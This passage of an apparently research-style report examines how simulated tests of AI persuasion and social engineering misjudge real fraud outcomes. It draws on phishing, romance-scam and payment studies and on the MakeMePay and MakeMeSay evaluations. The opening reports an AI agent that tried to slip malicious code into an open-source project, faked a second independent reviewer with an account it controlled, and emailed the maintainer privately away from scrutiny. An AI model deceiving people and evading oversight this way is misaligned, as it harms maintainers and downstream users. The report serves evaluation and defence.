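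Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, which confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer also confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the request.

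The second account made it look as though two people had independently reached the same conclusion, but one agent controlled both accounts. Demir could check the claim without relying on anyone's word because the code was available to test. Few targets of social engineering have such a direct test. An employee who receives a payment request, for example, can't test the request itself to find out whether the manager really sent it.

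AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters reports that Demir raised the alarm first. Whether the maintainer would have rejected the code without the warning is unknown. Holding the discussion in public helped because a stranger could read it and object. According to SC Media, the agent also emailed the maintainer privately, where nobody like Demir could have intervened. A third person also can't join a simulation in which one model plays the attacker and another plays the maintainer.

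One case can't show how often this happens in the real world. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### How often people check

In the survey behind *Exposed to Scams*, people who had reported a scam said whether they had discussed it with anyone while it was happening. Among those who engaged with the scammer, both those who chose not to discuss it and those who had nobody to discuss it with were significantly more likely to lose money. The report doesn't give percentages for either group.

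Talking to someone probably helps, and some respondents said a child or a card company had told them they were dealing with a scam. But people who already have doubts are also more likely to ask for a second opinion, so part of the difference may reflect doubts that would have protected them anyway. This objection applies less to the finding about people who had nobody to ask, because they didn't choose to keep quiet. They might still differ in other ways, since single, divorced and widowed respondents were more likely to be in this position.

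Of the people who engaged with a scam but lost nothing, only 26% researched the offer and 16% checked the scammer's background. By far the most common reason they gave for escaping was a feeling that something was wrong. The survey had no equivalent figures for victims, so we can't tell from it how often research failed. But it suggests that most people who escape do so without looking anything up. A simulated target can also express doubt, so a simulation that leaves out verification channels still keeps some of people's resistance.

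Other people can also check the story without being asked. Among respondents who engaged, 20% said that an organisation such as a bank or a wire transfer service had intervened or tried to. Of those, 51% avoided a loss, compared with about 57% of everyone who engaged. This comparison is biased against the interventions, because a bank teller usually steps in when the customer is about to send the money, and by then many of the people who would have escaped on their own have already done so. Calculating how many losses the interventions prevented would require knowing how many people at that stage would have stopped anyway.

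The respondents were not typical of scam targets either. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people who had filed a report with the Better Business Bureau and received 1,408 eligible responses. People who never realised they had been deceived would not have filed a report, so they were not invited.

### When one colleague protects the others

An employee who doesn't check anything may still benefit if a colleague is suspicious. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) examines this in a 15-month study at a large company, where 14,773 employees received simulated phishing emails during their normal work. The researchers added a button to the email program so that employees could report anything suspicious.

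Employees who used computers frequently for varied work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received. Those who seldom used computers reported 10.2%, and those who used them mainly for one specialised program reported 7.6%. Around 10% of the reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30% to 40% came within half an hour. On average, 68% of reports were accurate.

These rates are low for any one person, but an attack on many people needs only one early report to alert the organisation. Suppose that 100 employees receive the same email and decide independently whether to report it. With a reporting rate of 22% and a tenth of reports arriving within five minutes, each employee has a 2.2% chance of reporting it that quickly. The chance that at least one of them does is:

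1 − (1 − 0.022)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 89%

At the lowest reporting rate, 7.6%, the chance is about 53%. If the attacker emails only one employee, no colleague receives the email, so none can report it.

A report doesn't stop an attack until someone acts on it, and some people will have clicked by then. Lain and colleagues sent their simulated emails at random times instead of all at once, so they had to estimate how fast a company could detect a mass attack. They also looked at reports of real attacks from the last five months and found 252 large phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails, that the reports would have revealed soon after the campaigns began.

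Employees who fall for an attack sometimes realise it early enough to limit the damage. Of those who fell for a simulated phishing email and didn't see a training page afterwards, 6% reported it immediately. A company that hears about a stolen password within minutes can change it before the attacker does much with it. Evaluators who treat the attack as over once the target complies leave out these reports and the damage they prevent.

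A simulated conversation has a single target, so it can't show any of this. Running it a thousand times doesn't help, because the targets know nothing about each other. The result is closer to the success rate for a thousand people who have never met than for a thousand people in one company. The difference matters most when employees receive identical messages. Lain and colleagues recognised the rest of a campaign from one report by looking for similar emails. A language model can write a different message for each employee, which might make this harder.

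### Secrecy, isolation and control of the channel

Attackers know that their targets might check the story, and much of what they do is meant to prevent it. *Exposed to Scams* describes scripts in which scammers tell targets not to speak to anyone and coach them on how to answer a cashier's or bank teller's questions. A target who has rehearsed a false explanation can defeat a check that the bank initiates. In the Ferrari case, the attacker asked for discretion and told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement, which would have given him a respectable reason not to tell colleagues.

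An attacker can also choose a target who is already isolated, or approach one when the colleague they would most likely check with is away. Keeping the target on the phone has a similar effect, because it leaves them no time to call anyone else.

An attacker who can't stop the target from checking the story can try to control the answer. Some of the attackers who hijacked company email accounts replied when colleagues wrote back to ask whether a message was genuine. Kimi and DeepSeek invented phone numbers, the Hong Kong fraudsters staged a meeting, and the agent in AISI's test supplied a second reviewer. In each case, the target or an onlooker might have thought the story was confirmed, but every confirmation came from the attacker.

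A simulation in which the target can't check the story with anyone underestimates how much secrecy helps an attacker. Asking a target with no colleagues to keep quiet prevents nothing, but may still make it suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of real targets would check the story and discover the fraud. Suppose also that a demand for secrecy drives away 10% of targets immediately, but that only 10% of the rest then check. Without the demand, 50% of real targets would comply, and with it, 81% (0.9 × 0.9) would. In the simulation, the figures would be 100% without the demand and 90% with it, so the more effective attack would appear to be the less effective one.

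An attacker model that practises on simulated targets would therefore be as unlikely to learn to isolate people as to frighten them. But a model that has already learned about secrecy from its training text could use it on real people, even if an evaluation never rewarded that tactic.

### When the missing check matters

Leaving out verification inflates the attacker's success rate most when the target has a reason to check the story and can easily reach an honest, well-informed source. For example, an employee asked to change a contractor's bank details can call the contractor if the accounts department has the old number on file, and one who gets an email that claims to be from a manager in the next room can go and ask. Employees are more likely to check when the request is large or strange, and some organisations require a call before any such payment. A simulated employee who complies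 after ten messages may have done so only because the simulation included nobody else to ask.

Family-emergency calls are also easy to expose, because the target can phone the relative. If the simulated target can't do that, the calls will seem more effective than they are. The simulation probably also understates the fear that makes people comply, which has the opposite effect. The net error depends on how often real callers keep frightened people on the line.

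A check also has to come in time. At MacEwan University, the real contractor called only after the money had gone. Someone who enters a password on a false login page does it within seconds and usually suspects nothing. The students at Indiana could have asked the friend whose name was on the email, but most entered a valid password anyway. Adding a telephone to the simulation would change little for attacks this quick. Slower attacks leave more time for a check, especially if a bank delays the payment.

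Leaving out a way to check the story matters less when the attacker controls the channel people would normally use to check it. If an employee replies to a message from a hijacked account, the reply goes to the attacker, so letting a simulated target reply with questions wouldn't make the result more realistic. Phoning the account's owner, however, would reach the real person. The size of the error depends on whether people at that organisation normally check by email or by phone, and an evaluator who gives a simulated target tools for checking has to distinguish between the two.

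With extortion, the threat may be true, in which case checking would only confirm it. Friends or the police could still advise the target not to pay, but shame keeps many people from telling anyone. In this one respect, a simulated target with nobody to tell is in much the same position as many real victims.

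## What changes when the deception lasts days or weeks?

When a fraud lasts for weeks, the attacker has time to win the target's trust, but the target also has time to lose interest, notice a lie or mention the new contact to a relative. Most simulated conversations end within a dozen turns, so they don't measure either effect.

### How a long fraud proceeds

In romance baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the target into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes how criminal groups in Southeast Asia organise these scams. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 5 victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the rest held more senior or specialised roles.

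The researchers divide the fraud into three stages. In the first, Hook, workers send out large numbers of casual messages, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask anyone who replies about work, family, daily routine and investments. The second stage, Line, lasts for weeks or months. The worker texts every day, offers sympathy and gradually mentions having done well from investing. In the last stage, Sinker, a senior specialist takes over, gets the target to put money into a platform the group controls, and presses for larger sums. If the target tries to withdraw the money, the group invents fees or freezes the account. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

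Workers also drop targets along the way if they have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or don't warm to them, because a poor prospect isn't worth weeks of texting. Those who reach the last stage are therefore an unusual group. A simulated attacker has only one target and can't move on to a more promising one.

*The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) describes an older kind of romance fraud, in which the fraudster usually asks for money directly. Whitty interviewed 20 people who had fallen for a false online relationship. Sixteen had each lost between £300 and £240,000. The relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years.

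Her model has seven stages. In the first three, the target hopes to find an ideal partner, comes across a profile that seems to fit, and is groomed over a long period as the fraudster builds trust through constant messages. The fourth stage is the first real request for money. In the fifth, the requests continue until the target runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth. In the sixth, a few victims suffered sexual abuse over a webcam, and in the seventh, some were deceived again by the same fraudster or a new one.

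A refusal doesn't necessarily end the fraud. If the target won't pay at the fourth stage, the fraudster returns to grooming and tries again later. An evaluator who stops a simulation at the first refusal would count the attack as failed, although a real fraudster might have continued it.

*What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, a review of research from 2000 to 2021, found that Whitty's model was the field's dominant framework but also noted limitations. Her interviews and the newer ones come mostly from frauds that worked, so they can explain how people get drawn in but not how many others stopped replying in the first week.

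### What keeps people in the fraud

Whitty's interviewees described strong attachment. One woman chatted with the fraudster for about two hours every night and waited anxiously for his morning email. Some said they felt addicted. Attachment also lets the fraudster apply pressure by withdrawing. Another woman sent money after her fraudster had broken off the relationship and then resumed it, so refusing would have meant losing him again.

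People who have agreed to a minor request are more likely to agree to a bigger one, partly because they want to act consistently. In the scams Whitty studied, fraudsters often began by asking for a gift or a small sum. The first commitment doesn't have to involve money. One victim interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* refused to invest for a long time, so the fraudster praised this caution and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead.

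Early gains make the investment look real. The fake platforms display impressive profits, and the fraudsters often let the target withdraw some real money. Fortune (2025) reports similar payouts in task scams, a type of online job fraud in which people must pay to receive their next task. A small test withdrawal, though a sensible check, proves very little here because honest and dishonest platforms both pay it.

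Once people have paid, they become reluctant to stop, which economists call the sunk cost effect. Someone who has already sent £5,000 may send another £1,000 because quitting would make the first loss final. Whitty found this effect among her interviewees, although many were trying to save the relationship rather than the money. She also compares their experience to a near miss on a slot machine. A victim would pay for a plane ticket, expect to meet the partner, and then hear about an accident on the way to the airport.

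Whitty identified these mechanisms from victims' accounts and didn't test them separately, so her study can't show which matters most. But each depends on something that happened earlier, such as a payment, a successful withdrawal or months of evening conversations, and a simulated conversation that began five messages ago has no such history.

### Seven days with an AI and a human

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* also reports an experiment on trust, with volunteers recruited from a university community and related networks for a study of how people form relationships online. The 22 people who completed it came from 12 countries. Each texted two partners over WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other, unknown to the participant, was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed plans based on real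 scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the seventh day, each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people) and the human 18% (four). Participants also trusted the AI more, based on an average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), but for perceived reliability it could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive", much as Whitty's interviewees had described their fraudsters.

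The compliance figures are rough because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval around the AI's 46% runs from about 27% to 65%. Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, a difference that is significant on an exact test for paired data only if all four also installed the AI's. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and they gave different reasons, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

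The human partners lacked real fraudsters' months of practice and the desperation of people working under threat, and the researchers think a criminal group would probably do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI is better at this than the people who do it now. The researchers also expect university volunteers to be harder to deceive than typical targets because they probably know more about technology. This is plausible, but volunteers may also trust a partner more when a university has arranged the introduction.

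Installing a harmless app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and the researchers say the 46% doesn't predict financial loss. Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so they couldn't just stop replying. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew early because of the time it took or a lack of interest. Excluding them makes sense when comparing trust, but a fraudster would have lost them as targets. Counting them as people who didn't install the app lowers the AI's rate to 10 out of 32, or 31%.

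Nobody was asked to install an app on the first day, before the week of texting, so the experiment can't show how much that week increased compliance. This is its most important omission for this report's question.

### How time protects the target

When a deception lasts days or weeks, the target has time to reconsider. One man in Whitty's study started asking questions when the story became too much for him, and he left after the fraudster became aggressive. Another man ended contact after two weeks, when his supposed partner went to Nigeria and needed money. But he was still being deceived by a second fraudster, who had waited more than a year before asking for money.

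A longer fraud also requires the attacker to keep more lies consistent. One of Whitty's interviewees thought it strange that an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline. When she questioned it, the fraudster made up an explanation and she accepted it. Whitty attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can reduce by explaining one of them away. In the seven-day experiment, people also overlooked inconsistencies. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted a simple apology.

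The target's knowledge of the sender (k) and trust (t), the terms used earlier for messages from colleagues, both grow over time. The target has more chances to notice a contradiction but also more reason to overlook it. Which grows faster probably depends on how careful the fraudster is and how much the target wants the relationship to be real.

A deception that lasts days or weeks also gives friends and relatives time to ask questions. Most of Whitty's interviewees said that someone had warned them and that they had dismissed the warning. Interviews with victims probably understate how well warnings work, because someone whose sister talked them out of it in the first week would be unlikely to join a study of victims. In the Better Business Bureau survey, by contrast, people with nobody to talk to were more likely to lose money, which suggests that having someone to talk to helps.

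Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. Previously, the money generally had to arrive by the end of the next business day. The delay should help most when the target is acting in a panic. One of Whitty's interviewees sent more than £90,000 over a weekend, after about a month of grooming and a sudden plea for help. A delay of four business days might have given her time to calm down or speak to someone.

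A few days' delay is less likely to change the mind of someone who has believed in a relationship for a year. When a local branch blocked a transfer, some of Whitty's interviewees looked for another way to send money. The UK rules also apply only to sterling payments within the country, so they don't cover money sent directly abroad.

### Where short simulations stop

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) measures how long these conversations last. Its system, Chatterbox, uses language models to play victims and talk to real scammers, and it engaged with 568 scammer accounts over seven weeks in 2025. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest lasted 46 days. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment services typically came up only after about 75 messages.

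A ten-turn simulation contains only 20 messages, even if both sides send one each turn. In one Chatterbox conversation, the scammer took five days and 12 messages to suggest moving to another app. Bitcoin came up later, and on the twelfth day the scammer pushed the target to install a trading app. At that pace, a ten-turn simulation would have ended long before the scammer asked for money.

The attacker model can fit the fraud into ten turns by making its request sooner, but the evaluator then tests a hurried version. Hurrying matters little for a quick fraud such as Squire's marketplace scam, where the median payment came after three turns, but it removes most of what makes a romance or investment fraud work.

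The dialogues that Yuan and colleagues collected averaged 5.8 turns. Those that ended without a resolution, which the paper describes as a stalemate, averaged more than nine, close to the limit of ten. In a slow fraud, though, ten friendly turns with no result could be good progress for the attacker. Kumarage and colleagues partly allow for this by giving their middle grade to attackers who gain trust they could exploit later. But their simulation ends there, so it can't show how often that trust would lead to a loss.

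Real attackers also abandon conversations, even when the target always replies. Only 16.9% of Chatterbox's conversations produced a wallet address, link, payment account or similar detail. Some scammers may have found a better prospect or suspected a trap. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes an arms race in which scammers use AI to screen out fake victims while defenders try to make theirs more convincing. Other conversations ended for practical reasons, such as having no WhatsApp account available to continue them. The 16.9% therefore does not estimate how often real people reach the same point.

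### Can a summary replace weeks of living?

An evaluator could extend a simulation over many days by giving the simulated target a summary of what has already happened, though the design of this memory would affect the result. The AI partner in the seven-day experiment had a similar memory, which contained a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages.

Suppose the fraudster mentions a brother on the third day and claims to be an only child on the twentieth. If the simulated target works from a summary that leaves out the brother, it can't notice the contradiction. If it has the full transcript, it may notice more contradictions than a person who read the message weeks earlier while distracted. The evaluator would have to choose how much the target forgets, with little evidence about what would match people.

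The summary also has to convey how attached the target has become. Stating her attachment directly has the same problems as telling the model to be frightened. If the summary lists only events, the model has to infer from them how attached she would be.

Nothing happens to a simulated target between messages. Spokoyny and colleagues found that without timestamps, their model ignored gaps of several days and wished scammers good morning in the evening. Adding the time and date to each message helped. But timestamps don't add the events that might make a real target suspicious, such as a daughter asking why the new boyfriend never appears on video. An evaluator could write such events into the simulation, but would have to decide how often relatives intervene and how persuasive they are.

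The effect of sunk costs may be easier to imitate. *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which language models recommended continuing with failing projects when the prompt mentioned past spending, even though stopping had the higher expected value. A simulated target might therefore keep paying, as victims do, if its summary lists earlier payments. But recommending that a project continue is different from sending one's own savings, and the size of the effect may also differ. Evaluators could test this by changing only the amount already paid and comparing the results with human data.

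No simulation published in 2026 or earlier appears to measure how often a simulated target gives in after days or weeks of contact. Existing multi-day work with simulated victims has other aims. Chatterbox's personas are designed to be lonely and trusting so that they keep scammers talking, and human reviewers oversee what they send. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 seven-day dialogues, with 30 to 50 turns per day, to test whether content filters would detect romance baiting. The study's instructions determined how the fraud would unfold, so the dialogues can't show how often a target would resist.

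### Trust gained and targets lost

Whether patience pays depends on how many people leave while the attacker is building trust. If a share h of the remaining targets leaves each day and the attacker asks for money on day n, then:

Success rate = (1 − h)ⁿ × pₙ

Here pₙ is the share of those still in contact on day n who comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% would comply on the first day and 40% of those still in contact would comply on the thirtieth:

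| Illustrative case | Ask on day 1 | Ask on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 2% | 40% |
| 5% leave each day | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| 10% leave each day | 1.8% | 1.7% |

A short simulation would give a success rate of about 2%. If 5% of real targets left the conversation each day, that would be about a quarter of the true rate for a month-long attack. A month-long simulation in which the target had to keep replying would give 40%, nearly five times the true rate. If 10% left each day, a month of texting would work no better than a short attack.

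Withdrawals from the seven-day experiment averaged about 5% a day. But those participants had agreed to take part and would be paid for finishing, so people who get an unexpected message from a stranger probably leave much faster, especially at the start. Nobody seems to have measured the rate at which they leave between the later stages.

Trust would explain only part of the rise in compliance from 2% to 40%. People who have doubts leave early and fraudsters drop others, so those still in contact after a month were probably more willing to comply from the start. A simulation that kept one average persona in conversation for 30 days would miss this selection.

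AI could also change which targets criminal groups abandon. They drop doubtful targets because workers' time is limited, but an AI attacker could afford to keep texting them, since the language model in Chatterbox cost only about $2 a day at peak use. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than AI, so this may not be happening on a large scale yet.

Short simulations of slow frauds probably underestimate what an attacker can achieve by building trust. The interviews are stronger evidence for this than the seven-day experiment, which had no first-day request for comparison. We don't know how far the simulations also underestimate the success rate in the field, because that depends on how many people leave at each stage. A model that rarely succeeds at an investment scam in ten turns might still succeed with the few people who would talk to it for a month.

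## What difference does it make that a simulated target has nothing to lose?

People are more careful with their own money and passwords than with those a researcher has given them, at least once they notice the danger. A simulated target has nothing of its own to lose, so simulations probably overestimate how often people fall for attacks that require a large and obvious sacrifice. The error should be small when a real victim wouldn't notice the risk.

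### Playing a role with someone else's password

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, compared people who had something to lose with people who did not. Their 67 participants, mostly university students, all banked online with the same bank. Each sat alone in a room and did simple banking tasks, such as looking up an account balance. Nineteen played a doctor and logged in with a username and password that the researchers supplied. Another 20 played the same doctor but were also told that he wanted to protect his password. The other 28 used their own accounts.

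During the last three logins, the researchers showed customers increasingly obvious signs of an attack. They removed the browser's indicators of a secure connection, then the picture each customer had chosen for recognising the bank's real site. Finally, they replaced the login page with a warning that someone might be trying to fool the user and a recommendation to close the site. The connection was secure throughout.

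| Group | Entered the password without the security indicators | Entered it without the picture | Entered it despite the warning page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played a role | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Played a role that cared about security | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Used their own account | 27 of 27 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Across the two role-playing groups, 63% of participants entered the password despite the warning, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. A simple 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 1 to 52 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also scored each participant by how many signs they ignored before withholding the password, and the combined role-playing groups differed significantly from the own-account group on this score (p = 0.037). But the cleanest comparison is between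 the own-account group and the role players who had no extra instruction, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.184).

The gap also depends on three people in the own-account group whom the researchers excluded from the warning page results. They said they had entered their passwords, but the software recorded nothing. The group's rate would be 44% if they did enter them and 32% if they didn't.

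Patrick's *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the researchers misunderstood how people behave as research participants, and that their results overestimate how often people ignore such signs in ordinary life. Participants at a university may well trust the researchers and want to finish the tasks. This would affect everyone in the study, so it doesn't explain the gap between the groups, but it suggests that even 36% may be too high.

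In the four-cell design described earlier, the role players correspond to P₀ (a volunteer with a brief), and the own-account group is closer to P₁ (a real person in ordinary life). Using human role players therefore doesn't remove the error caused by missing stakes. Telling participants that their character cared about security didn't make them more careful, though the groups were too small to rule out some benefit.

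### What people say they would pay

Economists have measured the same problem with money by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what the same people, or a separate group, actually pay. People tend to say they would pay more than they do, which is called hypothetical bias.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people in hypothetical settings overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used stricter inclusion rules, such as requiring that the stated and actual amounts come from the same method, and kept 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to actual payments was 2.60, and the median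 was 1.35. The ratios ranged from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said they would, to 25.08. A few extreme results pull the mean up, so the median is a better guide to a typical study. For consumer goods, the later meta-analysis *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* found an average overstatement of 21%.

The bias seems to grow with the amount of money. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, the ratio of stated to actual payments is 1.84 when people say they would pay about $7, and 2.59 when they say about $27. Elsewhere they give a ratio of about 1 at $10, 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, but the ratio rises in both. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because a study whose participants happened to exaggerate a lot will have both a high stated amount and a high ratio. The consumer-goods analysis also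 found more bias for more valuable products, which makes a real effect more likely.

We can't apply these ratios directly to a simulated success rate, because they compare amounts of money rather than numbers of people. The attacker usually sets the amount, and the target decides whether to pay it. Suppose the share of people who would really pay R dollars is e^(−R/50), which makes the average maximum payment $50. If everyone overstates their maximum by a factor of 1.35, the median ratio, the share who say they would pay R dollars is e^(−R/67.5).

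| Illustrative request | Would really pay | Say they would pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 67% | 74% | 1.1 |
| $100 | 14% | 23% | 1.7 |
| $200 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 2.8 |

Even a constant overstatement therefore inflates the success rate by a larger ratio when the request is larger. In percentage points, the gap is largest for the middle request, because almost nobody pays the largest one with or without the overstatement. The pattern also depends on the assumed distribution. If more people were willing to pay very large sums, the ratio would rise more slowly or not at all.

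Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount. A target who either pays or refuses is making a choice, so the bias in simulated social engineering might be at the lower end. But the average actual payment in their data was under $12 and the highest was $95.50, far below what people lose to investment fraud.

### MakeMePay and the imaginary $100

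The people in these studies at least know what it is like to part with money, but the target in MakeMePay is a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* (2025), the attacker model is told that it is a successful con artist and must manipulate someone who has been awarded money into paying. The target, GPT-4o, is told that it has just been awarded $100 and should be rational about how to use it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each attacker.

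GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model tested, often by asking for only $2 or $3. If every payment had been $3, it would have collected 1.7% of the available money. OpenAI's deep research model collected the most, 21%. A model can therefore have the highest payment rate by asking for so little that the mark has hardly any reason to refuse.

Giving away this $100 differs from losing savings because the money is both new and imaginary. A person who gave away $20 of it would still be $80 better off than before the award, whereas someone who sends a fraudster $20 from savings is $20 worse off. GPT-4o doesn't get to keep what it refuses to give, and it has no expenses to cover. The target may not even be deceived, since a person can knowingly give $2 to a stranger who asks for help. Squire similarly describes MakeMePay as a test of persuading someone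 to donate rather than a real scam.

In Squire's own simulation, the buyer pays a delivery fee for furniture it wants, which is closer to an ordinary loss. But the persona prompts include no income, savings or bank balance, and according to the guarded buyer's prompt, the amount isn't what bothers this buyer. To pay, the model adds a marker to the message announcing the payment, and it is instructed not to wait for a better moment. A real payment takes several steps, and a person might reconsider at any of them.

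When OpenAI published the GPT-4.5 results, it said it was reconsidering its approach to testing persuasion because real-world risks also depend on how content is personalised, distributed and presented to people over time. Two months later, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework OpenAI uses to track severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, none of which directly replaces MakeMePay.

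Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's risk documents. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk tier alongside cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. However, it is unclear whether OpenAI still runs MakeMePay. The company's risk categories may change again, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Other evaluators can still use MakeMePay, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay* provides a version for the institute's testing software.

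### Real people giving away real money

An evaluator can also measure persuasion with real payments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people the chance to donate any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity Save the Children. Each person first had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers, or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

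Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated conversation, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give than the fundraisers did, and its donors also gave more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

This is much better evidence than MakeMePay that an AI system can get people to give away money, because participants could have kept whatever they donated. The similarity between the 21.3 pence and deep research's 21% is a coincidence. The first is an increase over a control group, the second is a share of all the money, and the models, requests and recipients were different.

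However, a donation differs from a fraud loss. The participants, who had agreed to take part in an online survey, knew the money was going to a charity, and it did. A fraud victim is deceived about where the money is going and would usually refuse if they knew the truth. The donors were also giving up part of a small windfall, their survey bonus, so the study doesn't show how they would treat a request for their savings.

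The study by Hackenburg and colleagues does support measuring payments rather than opinions. It cites earlier research in which AI's effects on people's attitudes could be uncorrelated with its effects on their behaviour. An attacker model that is good at changing what a target says might therefore be less good at getting the target to pay.

### When the victim doesn't see the stakes

The lack of real stakes may matter little, because people who believe a false story don't know they have anything to lose. Schechter and colleagues' results partly support this. When the security indicators disappeared, all the participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords, just as the role players did. When the picture disappeared, only two of them stopped. Real stakes made a clear difference only after the warning page appeared.

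The students at Indiana University also gave away their own passwords, and 72% did so when the email seemed to come from a friend. If the researchers had supplied the passwords, the rate could not have risen much.

A simple formula shows when the objection holds:

Perceived cost = C + pL

Here C is what the target expects to give up even if the story is true, p is how likely they think the story is to be false, and L is what else they would lose if it were false. People don't normally do this calculation, but it separates the loss they expect from the further loss they suspect.

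Entering a password on a fake login page costs nothing up front, though the person may lose everything in the account. If they suspect nothing, they see no chance of that loss and so perceive no cost. A simulated target, which really has nothing to lose, is in much the same position. But a $70 delivery fee costs a real person $70 even if the seller seems honest, so the simulated target's lack of stakes matters as soon as the seller asks for payment.

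A fake investment falls in between. The target expects to get the money back, so C is close to zero, but L is the whole deposit. If the target suspects a 1% chance of fraud, the perceived cost is $2 for a $200 deposit and $200 for a $20,000 deposit. Someone who would send $200 despite that doubt may hesitate over $20,000, or ask a relative about it. A simulated target loses no money in either case, even if it writes that $20,000 is a lot.

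Schechter and colleagues' results fit this account because the warning page would have raised p sharply. They don't prove it, because the warning always came last, after two other signs that may have already made participants more suspicious.

The simulated target also has nothing to lose by refusing. A real person who needs a job may fear missing an offer more than losing a small fee, and someone who believes a relative is in danger may see refusal as the greater risk. In these cases, the simulated target lacks a reason to comply as well as a reason to refuse, so the attack could succeed less often in simulation than it would against real people.

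### How the error should vary with the request

When the payment itself is the main thing at stake, the simulation should therefore overrate the attack more as the loss becomes larger and easier to see. MakeMeSay, another of OpenAI's tests, is at one extreme. The attacker tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word such as "crate" without GPT-4o realising that this is the aim. GPT-4.5 succeeded as the attacker 72% of the time. A person wouldn't lose anything by saying "crate" either, so missing stakes should hardly affect this result, although simulator bias still could. The same is true of installing a harmless app, as in the seven-day WhatsApp experiment. Entering a password on a convincing page is a serious loss, but most people don't see it at the time. Transferring one's savings is a large and visible loss, so a simulated target's agreement to do it is the weakest evidence of what a person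 would do.

The direct evidence for this pattern comes from studies of people. Schechter and colleagues' study supports the effect of visibility, but it used small groups and tested only one kind of warning. The research on hypothetical payments supports the effect of size, but mostly for small purchases and donations, and it deceived nobody. The participants in the Brigham Young University survey only said whether they would click, and neither they nor the donors in Hackenburg and colleagues' study faced a large loss. No published study seems to have varied the amount at stake while trying the same deception on people with real money and on models with imaginary money. The size of the error for a request of thousands of dollars is therefore unknown.

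## Which attacks does simulation overrate, and which does it underrate?

Simulation probably overrates bulk phishing the most, because most real recipients never read the message. It is most likely to underrate a short request from a colleague's hijacked account, because the recipient will usually read it and trust the sender. For four of the eight attack types compared here, some of the missing factors would raise the success rate and others would lower it, so the direction of the error is unknown.

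The best evidence would come from trying the same attack on both people and simulated targets. No published study seems to have done this for any of the eight attack types, so the judgments below rest on studies of people or on argument.

### Two attacks with the same simulated score

Suppose two attacks each succeed in 60% of simulated conversations. In one, the attacker is a stranger to the target, and in the other, he writes from a colleague's hijacked account. The table applies the four-factor formula to both, with invented inputs.

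| Illustrative attack | Attends | Complies | No outside check stops it | Carries it through | Field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold contact | 5% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Hijacked colleague's account | 90% | 75% | 70% | 90% | 43% |

The calculations are:

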